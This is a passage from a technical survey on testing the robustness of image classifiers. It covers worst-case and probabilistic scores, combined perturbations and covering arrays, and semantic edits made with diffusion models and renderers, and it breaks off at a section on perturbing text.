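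They also measured small random changes to every pixel, and for these the networks' ranking changes with the dial setting. The table gives the loss on CIFAR10 for three training methods, where lower is better.

| Training | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1000$ | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.1 |
| With random pixel changes | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.2 |
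| With adversarial pixel changes | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.4 |

The network trained on adversarial changes performs worst of the three at $q=1$ and best from $q=100$ on. Someone still has to choose a value of $q$ that suits the application, and a value such as 100 has no obvious practical meaning.

A test that tolerates a set share of failures is easier to interpret. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, argue that training against the worst case can be too conservative, and aim for networks that resist most perturbations instead of all of them. A test based on this idea might count an image as passed if the network is right on at least 95% of settings. Network E in the earlier example would then score 100% and network F 80%, the reverse of their order on worst-case accuracy. Robey and colleagues also use the conditional value at risk, which at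 a level of 0.95 is the average loss over the worst 5% of settings.

### Settings that never occur and frequencies nobody knows

Critics of worst-case scores object that the worst setting may never occur in use. A search makes this more likely because it looks for the most damaging settings, which can include combinations that no camera would meet and settings that change the right answer. Testers can reduce the problem by limiting the search. Theau and Ducoffe took their range of roll angles from flight: up to 5 degrees for ordinary crosswind and light turbulence, 10 to 15 for heavy turbulence, and 30 as a bank that airliners rarely exceed. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025), users state which kinds of data error are possible in their field, and the search looks for the worst case among those. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality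 Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) uses CMA-ES to vary object positions, lighting and camera position for robots, and repairs invalid scenes before running them. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) includes keeping the perturbation small as one of the search's goals.

These limits exclude impossible settings but still allow very rare ones. An airliner can bank 30 degrees, but on final approach that should be far rarer than a 3-degree bank, and a worst-case score gives failures at either angle the same weight.

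Average scores have the opposite weakness, since they depend on how often the tester assumes each setting occurs. Suppose a network is correct unless the camera rolls by more than 20 degrees. If the tester draws angles evenly between −30 and 30 degrees, its average accuracy is 67%. If rolls in use follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, its accuracy is about 95%, and with a standard deviation of 5 degrees it is above 99.9%. The result of an even draw also depends on the scale used. The widest contrast range that Theau and Ducoffe used runs from a factor of 0.4 to 2.5. Drawing the factor evenly makes 29% of the pictures lower in contrast than the original, while drawing its logarithm evenly makes 50% of them lower. The worst case over the range is the same either way.

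Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, point out that testers rarely know the true frequencies and that the usual Gaussian or uniform choice is only an illustration. They suggest naming a set of plausible distributions and reporting the lowest average accuracy under any of them. This score is at least the worst-case accuracy and at most the average under any distribution in the set. If the set contains every possible distribution, the score equals the worst case, because one distribution puts all its weight on the most harmful setting. Testers must still judge which distributions are plausible, but a range, such as a standard deviation of roll between 3 and 8 degrees, is easier to defend than a single exact figure. In their experiments on three sets of small images, the score was lower than the averages under the usual distributions. They search only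 a limited class of distributions, however, so the true minimum could be lower still.

The choice also depends on how often the system sees the same object. If a car's camera films a sign in 30 frames and each frame has an independent 1% chance of being misread, the chance that at least one is misread is 26%. If the car brakes on any single reading, the tester needs something close to a worst-of-30 score. A car that takes a majority vote over the frames would almost never be wrong, so average accuracy describes it better. Real frames are not independent, because a dirty lens or a crooked sign affects all of them. When one bad setting lasts for the whole encounter, voting helps little, and the tester needs to know how many signs have such a setting and how often it occurs.

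## Several perturbations at once

A car camera filming at dusk in the rain takes dark, noisy pictures, and the long exposure and the drops on the lens also blur them. Testing one family of perturbations at a time shows how much each fault alone lowers a network's performance, but these separate losses give only a rough idea of the loss when the faults occur together.

### When losses do not add up

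Two perturbation families interact when the harm done by one depends on whether the other is present. Let $A_0$ be the clean accuracy, $A_1$ and $A_2$ the accuracy under each family alone, and $A_{12}$ the accuracy under both. The interaction is the combined loss minus the sum of the separate losses:

$$I=(A_0-A_{12})-\big[(A_0-A_1)+(A_0-A_2)\big]$$

Suppose a network scores 95% on clean pictures, 90% in low light and 85% under blur, so the separate losses are 5 and 10 points. If it scores 60% on dark, blurred pictures, it has lost 35 points, and $I$ is 35 − 15 = 20. If it scores 85%, it has lost 10 points and $I$ is −5, probably because the pictures it misclassifies in low light are ones it also misclassifies under blur.

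Two perturbations can have a large interaction in accuracy even when their effects on the margin add exactly. Suppose a network classifies an image correctly with a margin of 1.0, and low light and blur each lower the margin by 0.6. The network is still right under either one alone, with a margin of 0.4, but wrong under both, with a margin of −0.2. The interaction appears because accuracy depends only on whether the margin is positive.

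Maharana and colleagues measured the losses from separate and combined perturbations on video clips, using CAV-MAE, a network that recognises events from picture and sound. The table gives its accuracy in percent at severity level 5, averaged over their 15 perturbation types.

| Clips | Clean | Picture damaged | Sound damaged | Both damaged | Sum of separate losses | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
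| VGGSound | 65.5 | 56.0 | 50.5 | 35.5 | 24.5 | 30.0 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 88.1 | 75.5 | 81.0 | 58.2 | 19.7 | 30.0 |

The interaction is 5.5 points on VGGSound and 10.2 on Kinetics-Sounds, probably because the network can rely on the intact source when only one is damaged, but not when both are. The comparison covers one network at the harshest level, so the interaction could be smaller at milder levels.

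*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and colleagues, 2026) multiplies accuracies instead of adding losses. If a network scores 0.9 under one perturbation and 0.8 under another, and the two act independently, its expected accuracy under both is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. This is right only if the network makes no errors on clean inputs. One of the paper's test systems, an object detector, scores 82.2% on unaltered street scenes, so the formula would give 67.6% for two harmless perturbations. Dividing the product by the clean accuracy corrects this. With that correction, the expected accuracy under independence for CAV-MAE with both sources damaged is 43% on VGGSound and 69% on Kinetics-Sounds. The measured scores are 8 and 11 points lower.

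### The order of the changes

The result also depends on the order of the perturbations. Suppose a tester adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.18 to each pixel, then blurs the picture by replacing each pixel with the average of a 3×3 square. Averaging nine independent noise values cuts the standard deviation to a third, or 0.06. If the tester blurs first, the noise keeps its standard deviation of 0.18. Similarly, halving a picture's brightness after adding noise halves the noise too, so the noise is half as strong relative to the scene as it would be if the tester added it after darkening.

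The physics of a camera determines most of the order in which to apply perturbations. Fog and rain affect the light before it reaches the lens, the lens blurs it, the sensor adds noise, and compression comes last. Applying the perturbations in an arbitrary order, such as alphabetically, can produce images that no camera would take.

How much the order of perturbations matters depends on the perturbation families. In *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues (2021) tried several orders for blur, brightness, contrast, rotation, scaling, shear and shifting, and found that the order had "minimal impact" on predicted steering angles. They give no numbers for this, and they did not include noise, for which order ought to matter most.

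### Covering arrays

Fifteen perturbation families, each absent or at one of five severity levels, give $6^{15}$ combinations, about $4.7\times10^{11}$. Testing the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs under every combination would take about 75,000 years at 10,000 photographs a second. The number is larger still if different orders of the same perturbations are counted separately. For three families, Arif and colleagues count 216 combinations when order is ignored and 916 when it is included.

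Software engineers met this problem long ago with programs that have many settings, and they answer it with combinatorial testing. Each thing that can vary is a factor, here a perturbation family, and each factor has a list of values, here "absent" and the five levels. A configuration gives every factor one value. The method goes like this:

1. Choose a strength $t$, the number of factors whose joint effects the test has to reach. With $t=2$ the method is called pairwise testing.
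2. List every combination of values for every group of $t$ factors. Fifteen families form 105 pairs, and each pair has 6 × 6 = 36 combinations of values, which makes 3,780.
3. Write configurations until each combination on the list occurs in at least one of them.

The finished table of configurations is a covering array. The $t$-way coverage of a set of tests is the share of the listed combinations that the set contains, so a covering array has 100% coverage.

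Each configuration of 15 families covers 105 pairs of values, one for each pair of families, so covering all 3,780 pairs takes at least 3,780/105 = 36 configurations. The true minimum is higher, because 36 configurations would have to contain every pair of values exactly once, and no such table exists for more than three factors with six values each (this is Euler's 36 officers problem). With $t=3$, there are 455 × 216 = 98,280 combinations, and covering them takes at least 216 configurations.

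A case with three families, each absent (0) or present (1), is small enough to build by hand. There are eight configurations and 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of values. Begin with the four combinations of the first two families, low light and blur. Then fill in the rain column so that rain is once absent and once present beside each value of low light, and likewise beside each value of blur:

| Configuration | Low light | Blur | Rain |
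|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The array covers all 12 pairs with half the configurations. But it leaves out the combination of low light, blur and rain, which is the dusk drive that prompted the test. Swapping every 0 and 1 gives another four-row array with the same pairwise coverage, and this one includes the triple combination and each family alone. It omits the clean case, but a tester will measure clean accuracy anyway, so it is the better choice here.

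Tools build larger arrays in much the same way. ACTS, the program that Chandrasekaran and colleagues use, starts by covering the first $t$ factors, then adds the other factors one at a time, with extra rows where necessary.

Ordinary covering arrays combine too many perturbations in each test. In an array for the 15 families, each family is absent from only about one row in six, so a typical row applies 12 or 13 perturbations to the same image. The image would be almost unrecognisable, and one strong perturbation would hide the effect of the others. A tester can instead test each family alone and each pair of families together. That takes 75 + 105 × 25 = 2,700 configurations, 36 times as many as ImageNet-C has, but the tester can trace each failure to one or two families. Families that overlap heavily, such as the three noises, might be treated as one, which would reduce the number of configurations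 considerably.

### Combinations in data, in images and in a learned space

Combinatorial coverage can also describe a dataset that was not designed to cover combinations. NIST, the US standards agency, has promoted combinatorial testing for software, and argues that input coverage may be the only way to judge whether tests of an autonomous system are adequate. Software tests are usually judged by the share of the program's code they run, but this measure means little for a network, which runs the same calculations on nearly every input.

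*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) treats the dimensions of a data set's inputs and outputs as factors and divides continuous ones into ranges. Suppose the training photographs for a car show dry days, rainy days and dry nights. Each condition appears, so 1-way coverage is 100%, but one of the four pairs, rain at night, is missing, so 2-way coverage is 75%. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) uses a measure of the difference between two data sets, which would flag rain at night if the car's test drives contained it. These measures ignore frequency, so one photograph of a rainy night counts as much as a thousand. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) weights the values of each condition. It assumes that experts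 can name conditions that are largely independent, but dusk, rain and headlight glare are not.

*Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018) describes the first use of the method on neural networks, with neurons as the factors. Chandrasekaran and colleagues applied it to input images instead. They used 19 photographs from a driving data set and seven perturbation families with ten settings each. For each photograph, they kept only the settings that, applied alone, changed the predicted steering angle by at most 2.5 degrees in all three networks under test. This left between 16 and 50 of the 70 settings. They then used the ACTS tool to generate pairwise tests from these settings, usually about 120 per photograph.

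In 121 tests on one photograph, the network Autumn exceeded the tolerance of 2.5 degrees in 29 and the network Chauffeur in 95. Each change was within tolerance on its own, so the failures must come from combinations. This is only weak evidence that the changes interact, because seven changes that each shift the output by 2 degrees can add up to 14 degrees without any interaction. The list of settings has no value for "absent", so each test seems to apply every family that has a surviving setting, and the study does not trace failures to particular pairs.

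The correct steering angle is uncertain too, since a driver who sees the road shifted sideways might well steer differently. As a second check, the researchers compared the three networks with each other. For one photograph, the networks disagreed on 86 of 121 tests at a tolerance of 2.5 degrees, on 29 at 5 degrees and on none at 7.5 degrees, so the choice of tolerance largely determines the result.

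In a follow-up, *Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2021) compared their pairwise pictures with those of DeepTest, an earlier tool. With equal numbers of pictures from each method, the pairwise ones activated more of one network's neurons for 18 of the 19 photographs. They did not count errors, and Arif and colleagues note that activating more neurons does not reliably find more errors. The follow-up also left for later work a comparison with randomly chosen combinations, which would show whether using a covering array helps.

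Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024), in *CIT4DNN*, use a variational autoencoder to find the factors. This is a neural network that compresses and rebuilds images, like the filters Riccio and Tonella examined. It encodes each image as a list of 8 to 30 numbers, depending on the data set. The possible lists form the latent space, and each number is a factor. They divide each factor's range into 20 intervals of equal probability, build a covering array over the intervals, and turn each row into an image. Depending on the data set, full pairwise coverage took 528 to 832 images, and full 3-way coverage took about 13,500 to 29,700.

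They could also restrict the array to rare combinations, far from the centre of the latent space. They counted a fault when two networks trained on the same data gave clearly different answers.

| Data set | Ordinary region: faults / tests | Rarest region: faults / tests |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 768 / 14,658 | 3,145 / 16,073 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 5,537 / 29,702 | 7,320 / 29,717 |
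| Simulated driving (Udacity) | 1,567 / 26,028 | 1,559 / 26,071 |

The fault rate rises from 5% to 20% for digits and doesn't change for driving. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) criticises CIT4DNN for seeking rare inputs instead of a model's weak points, and the driving result fits that criticism. Disagreement between two networks is also an imperfect sign of error, because both may be wrong in the same way, or the image may have no right answer.

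Random sampling needed 3.3 to 7.2 times as many images as the array to reach full 3-way coverage in the ordinary region. In the rarest region it had not reached full coverage after an hour, even with 1.5 billion draws for the digits. The array is therefore an efficient way to reach coverage. Dola and colleagues do not report how many faults the random images revealed, so it remains unclear whether coverage itself helps find faults. The factors also have no names, so a tester can report that the tests combined interval 3 of the fifth number with interval 17 of the eighth, but not that they included blur at dusk.

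### Do network failures involve few factors?

Combinatorial testing relies on the observation that each failure in ordinary software usually involves very few factors. If no failure needs more than three, a 3-way array will trigger them all. The observation makes sense for programs, where a bug often appears only under a condition such as "if it is night and the wipers are on", whatever the other settings are. Chandrasekaran and colleagues only hypothesize that it also holds for neural networks.

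Neural networks add up thousands of small influences, so many mild perturbations together may cause an error that no two of them would. Suppose each of seven perturbation families lowers an image's margin of 1.0 by 0.3. The network would misclassify the image only when at least four families were combined, so tests with one or two families would all pass. A covering array might catch the failure because its rows apply many families at once, but pairwise coverage doesn't guarantee it.

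Some evidence favours the hypothesis. NIST cites a 2023 comparison by Klück, Li and colleagues on automated driving systems, in which arrays of strength three found every listed type of fault, while search-based and random testing did not always do so. However, driving systems usually contain a lot of ordinary code, which may explain the few-factor pattern.

Arif and colleagues come closer to testing networks themselves. For each of five tasks, four with images and one with text, they combined three perturbation families at five severity levels and measured the 91 configurations with at most two families present. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on these results, used it to predict the 125 configurations with all three families, and then measured those too. Averaged over regions of the grid, the predictions were usually within 7 points of the measured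 results. The largest error was 10.9 points, in the region where all three families were at level 3 or above. The method needs 58% fewer runs than measuring every configuration, and it also worked for four families.

So tests of pairs provide most of the information about average accuracy, at least for these tasks. But a prediction error of 10 points at high severity is larger than many differences between competing models, and adding a few three-family tests improved the predictions, which suggests that triples have some effect of their own. Average accuracy also reveals little about the rare pictures on which a model fails only when four perturbations are combined. A direct test would take pictures on which the model fails under several families, remove the families one by one, and record the smallest group that still causes the failure. Neither Chandrasekaran and colleagues nor Arif and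 colleagues report such a count.

### Impossible and unreadable combinations

Some combinations can't occur, such as direct sun glare at night. The tester can list these as constraints, and the tool then builds an array without them. Excluding a combination can make the array longer. If sun glare replaces blur in the small array, the tool must remove configuration 4, a dry night with glare. That was the only row with a dry night and the only one with glare on a dry road. Those two pairs now need separate rows, so the array grows from four rows to five.

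Unreadable images are harder to rule out when perturbations are combined, because changes that are each mild may together ruin an image. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the example of lowering brightness by 80%, which leaves a midday photograph viewable but may turn one taken at sunset completely black. Their filter does not solve this, because it checks one change at a time. It is also circular, because it relies on the networks' own outputs. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that methods that work in a latent space also often have trouble keeping their images meaningful.

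Limiting the total severity is simple but crude. Arif and colleagues show two altered copies of one photograph whose severity levels both add up to 10. The Kernel Inception Distance, which measures how much a set of images differs from the unaltered ones, is 0.043 for the copy with four families of perturbation and 0.088 for the copy with three. They judge the first copy probably valid and the second probably invalid. They can predict this distance for untested combinations in the same way as accuracy, and leave out those above a threshold. But they also found pictures with equal distances of which only one was identifiable. Like the filters that Riccio and Tonella examined, the distance measures resemblance to familiar images, and people still have to set the threshold.

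Maharana and colleagues avoid the problem by basing each perturbation type on a scene and pairing one change to the picture with one to the sound. Smoke, for example, combines grey haze with sirens, and rain combines drops with the noise of a downpour. This gives 75 combinations, nearly all of them plausible, out of the 5,625 that freely pairing types and levels would allow. It also excludes some plausible pairs, such as falling snow with a shouting crowd, which is common at ski races.

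## Changes of scene and content made with generative models

A semantic change alters what a picture shows, such as its background, viewpoint, season, material or style, without changing the object's class. Filters for blur, noise or fog calculate each new pixel from the pixels already in the photograph, so they can draw falling snow over a car but can't pile snow on its roof, place it on a beach or show it from behind. To make these changes, a program has to separate the object from its surroundings and generate parts of the scene that the camera never recorded.

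Photographing the variations is slow. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that ObjectNet, a set of real photographs with varied backgrounds, took 5,982 workers. Many testers therefore make the pictures with a renderer or a diffusion model. A renderer, such as a video game engine, computes a picture from three-dimensional models of the objects and the light. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text description, until a picture appears.

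### From an attribute to a failure

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, automated the whole process for photographs from 15 ImageNet classes that networks often recognise by their surroundings:

1. **Pick an attribute.** A captioning program describes the photograph in a sentence. A language model rewrites one part of the sentence: the subject, another object, an adjective, the background or the type of picture. For a photograph labelled "dog sled", it might replace the huskies with schnauzers.
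2. **Check the text.** A filter discards rewrites that touch the label itself.
3. **Edit the picture.** A diffusion model works out the noise from which it would reproduce the original, then generates the picture again with the new caption, reusing internal values that hold the layout in place.
4. **Filter the pictures.** CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, checks that the picture changed in the same direction as the caption.
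5. **Run the classifier and attribute the failures.** The tester compares the results on original and edited pictures and groups the losses by attribute.

ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 79.9% on the originals to 74.0% on the edited pictures, ConvNeXt's from 85.4% to 81.2%, and that of CLIP, used as a classifier, from 56.3% to 48.3%. Background changes reduced the networks' confidence in the right answer most. Because one photograph can supply several edits and another none, the two averages do not cover the same mix of photographs, and part of each drop may come from which photographs passed the filters.

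Other tasks need a different editing step. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so an edit that moves an object's outline also changes the correct answer. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) guides the diffusion model with an outline of the object, and reports that changes to single objects significantly affect the networks. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) is closer to a directional test than to a robustness test, because its edits deliberately change the evidence and a vision-language model passes only if it reports what the edited picture shows.

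### Full control or realism

*PUG* (2023) contains sets of images rendered with the Unreal Engine, a game engine. One set combines 70 animals with 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles, for a total of 215,040 images. If a network recognises an elephant on a road but not the same elephant, in the same pose, in a museum, the background must be the cause. A diffusion model can't guarantee this, since it may also change the elephant slightly.

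A second set has 88,328 pictures of objects from 151 ImageNet classes and varies one factor at a time. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network | ImageNet photographs | Object turned about its vertical axis | Object tipped forwards or backwards | Size | Background | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 38.0 | 23.6 | 35.7 | 29.5 | 13.6 |
| ViT-Base | 84.3 | 38.0 | 21.8 | 33.0 | 26.6 | 4.1 |
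| Swin | 83.6 | 56.9 | 35.3 | 52.9 | 42.0 | 19.1 |

ViT-Base does better than Swin on photographs but worse on every rendered factor. The gap between the photographs and the other columns combines the effect of the factor with that of switching from photographs to renderings, so it doesn't measure how much turning an object lowers performance. Comparisons between the rendered columns are safer, and suggest that these networks handle an object seen from the side much better than one tipped over.

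Rendering gives more control over an image, but it is harder to extend to many classes and changes. PUG: ImageNet needed 724 three-dimensional objects to cover 151 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) points out that renderers have great difficulty with some changes, such as snow. A diffusion model needs only a description, but it may ignore part of it, as *PUG* notes. Prabhu and colleagues add that changing one word can alter the whole picture.

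### Keeping only the hardest pictures

For ImageNet-D, Zhang and colleagues used the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to generate images of 113 kinds of object, each combined with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. One version of CLIP classified 94% to 96% of these images correctly, compared with 75% of ImageNet photographs. The researchers then kept only the images that four networks (three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50) misclassified and had people remove the bad ones, which left 4,835.

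ResNet-101 scored 12.6% on this set, compared with 67.7% on ImageNet. LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about pictures, scored 72.0%, compared with 89.1% on ImageNet. But it only had to choose between the right answer and the wrong answer that CLIP ranked highest, so guessing would score about 50%.

Most of the difficulty comes from how the images were selected. When Zhang and colleagues selected ordinary ImageNet photographs in the same way, a CLIP version that was not among the four models used for selection scored 11.1% on them and 21.9% on ImageNet-D. The scores therefore don't estimate how often a new background makes a network fail. The older benchmark ImageNet-A was built from real photographs with a similar rule. According to *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), it includes only pictures for which ResNet-50 models gave the right class less than 15% confidence.

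As with the tools that Riccio and Tonella examined, keeping only failures raises the share of wrong labels. If the generator draws the wrong object in 2 of 100 pictures and the networks misclassify 4 of the 98 correct pictures, the wrong pictures make up 2% of the pool but a third of the failures. ImageNet-D therefore needed human review more than an unselected set would have.

### Sliders and other measures of severity

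A picture of a backpack in a wheat field is either there or not, so ImageNet-D has no severity levels. Dünkel and colleagues added them for 100 ImageNet classes and 14 changes: eight styles, such as cartoon and painting, and six kinds of weather. For each class and change they trained an adapter, a small set of adjustments $\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$ to the generator's weights $\theta$, which moves the output from "a picture of a dog" towards "a picture of a dog in heavy snow". The slider strength $s$ multiplies the adjustments:

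$$\theta^*=\theta+s\cdot\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

They left the adapter off for the first quarter of the noise-removal steps, which fix the layout, so the dog stays roughly where it was as the snow increases. They made 420,000 pictures at strengths from 0 to 2.5, and their filter kept 192,168. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over all 14 changes. The last row gives the percentage of pictures in which people could clearly identify the change.

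| Slider strength | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91 | 90 | 89 | 85 | 80 | 72 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 93 | 93 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 79 |
| DeiT3-Base | 91 | 91 | 90 | 88 | 84 | 79 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87 | 87 | 87 | 86 | 85 | 82 |
| Change clearly visible | – | – | 24 | 49 | 76 | 84 |

As the change gets stronger, ConvNeXt loses its two-point lead over DeiT3 and ends level with it, while CLIP moves from last place to first. A test at a single strength would not show either trend. At strength 1, people could clearly see the change in only a quarter of the pictures, so the small losses there are weak evidence of how the models handle snow or cartoons.

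Dünkel and colleagues also record each image's failure point, the lowest strength at which the network misclassifies it. With snow, failures accumulate gradually as strength increases. With the cartoon style, many networks fail abruptly at a strength of about 1.5, possibly because they predict "comic book", an ImageNet class, which is arguably not an error for a cartoon of a dog.

Slider strength, like the numbered levels of ImageNet-C, can't be compared between kinds of change. Raising it doesn't always strengthen the change either. Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP to measure how strongly each picture showed the change, and found that this measure rose in 73% of the steps up in slider strength. If the steps were independent, it would rise four times in a row in only 28% of sequences.

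An alternative is to define severity by feature distance, which is how far an edit moves the picture in the internal representation of some network. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) uses such a distance to test whether a slider moves evenly. It calculates each step's share $p_i$ of the total change in meaning, judged by a model that answers questions about the picture, and its share $q_i$ of the total feature distance, and adds up the differences:

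$$\mathrm{MID}_{\text{dist}}=\frac12\sum_i|p_i-q_i|$$

If four steps have equal feature distances but account for 10%, 10%, 70% and 10% of the change in meaning, the score is 0.45. A slider scores 0 if meaning and appearance change in proportion. Abrupt jumps are common, and *SliderEdit++* (2026) shows them in existing editing sliders.

Feature distance has the same weakness as grading by a reference model's errors, because what counts as a large change depends on the network that supplies the features. A tester also cannot compare an edited picture with a correct one. *UniSlider* (2026) explains that a continuous edit has no ground truth, since infinitely many pictures satisfy the same instruction at the same strength.

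### Errors that come from the generator

An edit can destroy the object it was supposed to leave alone. ImageNet has a class for the space bar of a keyboard, and when Prabhu and colleagues replaced the typewriter in one picture from this class with a stapler, the space bar disappeared too. Dünkel and colleagues show a generated ladybird without spots. Edits also introduce unrequested changes. Turning a woman into a lifeguard also altered her apparent gender and made her muscular, so a tester couldn't attribute a failure to the change of occupation alone. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026), which builds sequences such as one in which a samosa gradually changes from triangular to round, still describes a fully controlled benchmark of this kind as a challenge.

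Generators also leave traces that people may not notice. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) trained a network to identify which generator had made a picture, and it was still 99.4% accurate after the pictures were cut into 32-pixel squares and the squares shuffled. These traces differ between generators. *GenSyn10* (2026) trained 17 types of network to tell real pictures from generated ones, and they lost roughly 4 to 18 points on a generator they had not seen.

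A trace of the generator that one network can learn to detect may not affect another that only classifies objects. It is more likely to affect a model trained on generated pictures. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026) adapted a model to spot physically impossible scenes and attributed a gap of 23.2 points to cues from how the test pictures were made. For ordinary classifiers, Dünkel and colleagues measured the generator's effect without changing the scene. ResNet-50 recognised 68% of pictures made from a plain description, and 74% after they had taught the generator what ImageNet's photographs of each class look like. This six-point difference is as large as many losses that testers attribute to a new background.

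The filter can introduce its own bias, especially if it resembles the model under test. A common filter uses CLIP to check that the picture still matches the name of its class. On hand-labelled pictures, it removed 90% of those that no longer showed their class, but also 36% of those that still did, and the valid pictures it removed tended to be hard to classify. If a network misclassifies 30 of 100 valid pictures and the filter discards 36 of the 100, including 25 of those 30, the network's measured accuracy rises from 70% to 92% (59 of 64).

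Dünkel and colleagues combined four filters, two that compare the picture with the text and two that compare the edited picture with the unedited one, and discarded any picture that failed at least two. This removed 88% of the bad pictures and only 12% of the good ones. But the filters rely on CLIP and DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled pictures, and the benchmark ranks versions of both. At the strongest setting, the CLIP version in the table loses 5 points and ResNet-50 loses 19. CLIP was trained on far more varied pictures, which could explain much of this difference, but it was also used to select the test pictures. Scores on a sample filtered only by people would show how much the choice of filters affects the results.

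### Whether the failure counts against the model

Zhang and colleagues count a misread picture as a failure of the network, because people easily recognise the object. Dünkel and colleagues are more cautious, saying they can't always attribute a failure to the change they intended. Similarly, *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) cautions that pictures generated to explain a classifier's decisions may reflect the generator's tendencies as much as the classifier. For car cameras, *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) argues that unrealistic weather in test pictures reveals little about how a system would behave on the road.

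Some of this disagreement arises because people are making different claims. If people can recognize what a picture shows and the network can't, the network has made an error, however the picture was produced. Showing that the new background caused the error requires a comparison with the same picture without that background. Showing that the network will fail in real wheat fields requires evidence from real wheat fields.

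In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 further on generated pictures that the selecting networks had classified correctly. Its accuracy rose by 19.3 points on ImageNet-D but by only 4.6 on the real photographs in ObjectNet. The network's original errors on ImageNet-D were therefore probably due in part to unfamiliarity with generated pictures, or with this particular list of backgrounds.

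Testers have used these checks:

| Check | Benchmark | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge whether the label still fits | LANCE | 50 edited pictures | Label plausible for 95% |
| People judge whether the label still fits | ImageNet-D | 679 workers, 1,540 tasks | 91.09% agreement |
| People judge whether the label still fits | CNS-Bench | 300 filtered pictures | 1% no longer showed the class |
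| Hand check of the text filter | LANCE | 500 edited captions | 2.8% false alarms, 1.6% missed label changes |
| Regeneration without an edit | LANCE | The original test photographs | Accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points |

The regeneration check shows that passing a photograph through the generator does little harm by itself, but it can't rule out artefacts that appear only when the generator has to redraw half the scene. Prabhu and colleagues made a better control by swapping arbitrary words in the captions to produce random edits. By a statistical measure of image sets, these pictures differed from the originals about as much as the targeted edits did, yet ResNet-50 lost only 1.0 point on them, compared with 5.8 on the targeted edits. The content of the edit therefore mattered more for ResNet-50 than the editing itself. The evidence is weaker for CLIP, which lost 6.1 points on random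 edits and 8.0 on targeted ones.

The rate of spoiled labels limits what a small drop can prove. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the edited pictures no longer shows the class, and the measured accuracy is $A_e$, the accuracy on the valid pictures lies between

$$\frac{A_e-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{A_e}{1-\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.05$, as in the human check of LANCE, ResNet-50's true accuracy lies between 72.6% and 77.9%, so its drop in accuracy could be as small as 2 points. The upper end is more likely, because a network will seldom answer "space bar" for a picture without one. For ConvNeXt, the upper end is 85.5%, at which it would have no drop. The 5% is an estimate from only 50 pictures, so the true value could easily be 2% or 10%.

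Bad pictures are less likely to explain the accuracy losses in CNS-Bench, which reach 19 points, because only 1% of the pictures checked were bad. Even if all three bad pictures came from the strongest setting, which supplies a sixth of the set, they would make up only about 6% of the pictures there.

Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs from OOD-CV, a collection that includes real snow, rain and fog. On generated weather, the network scored about 95% up to strength 1.5 and then declined, but it always did better than on the real photographs, where it scored 70% in snow, 66% in rain and 63% in fog. The researchers attribute the gap to other faults in the real photographs, such as poor image quality and noise. They may be right, but generated weather that is milder or tidier than real weather would produce the same gap, and the fog figure comes from 24 photographs. Photographs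 of the same objects in clear and bad weather could separate the two explanations, but this is the hardest check to arrange.

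## Perturbing text for classifiers and language models

A tester can darken a photograph by one percent, but the smallest possible edit to a sentence adds, removes or replaces a whole character. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable, whereas two different pictures can look the same. Changing a single letter can also reverse the meaning, as when "now" becomes "not". Text has no built-in scale of strength, as rotation does with its angle, so testers have to decide what to count.

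Most current text systems are language models, neural networks that produce text one piece at a time. A program first splits the input into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. A misspelling can break a familiar word into rare fragments, so an edit that a person may hardly notice can give the model a very different input.

### One sentence at each level

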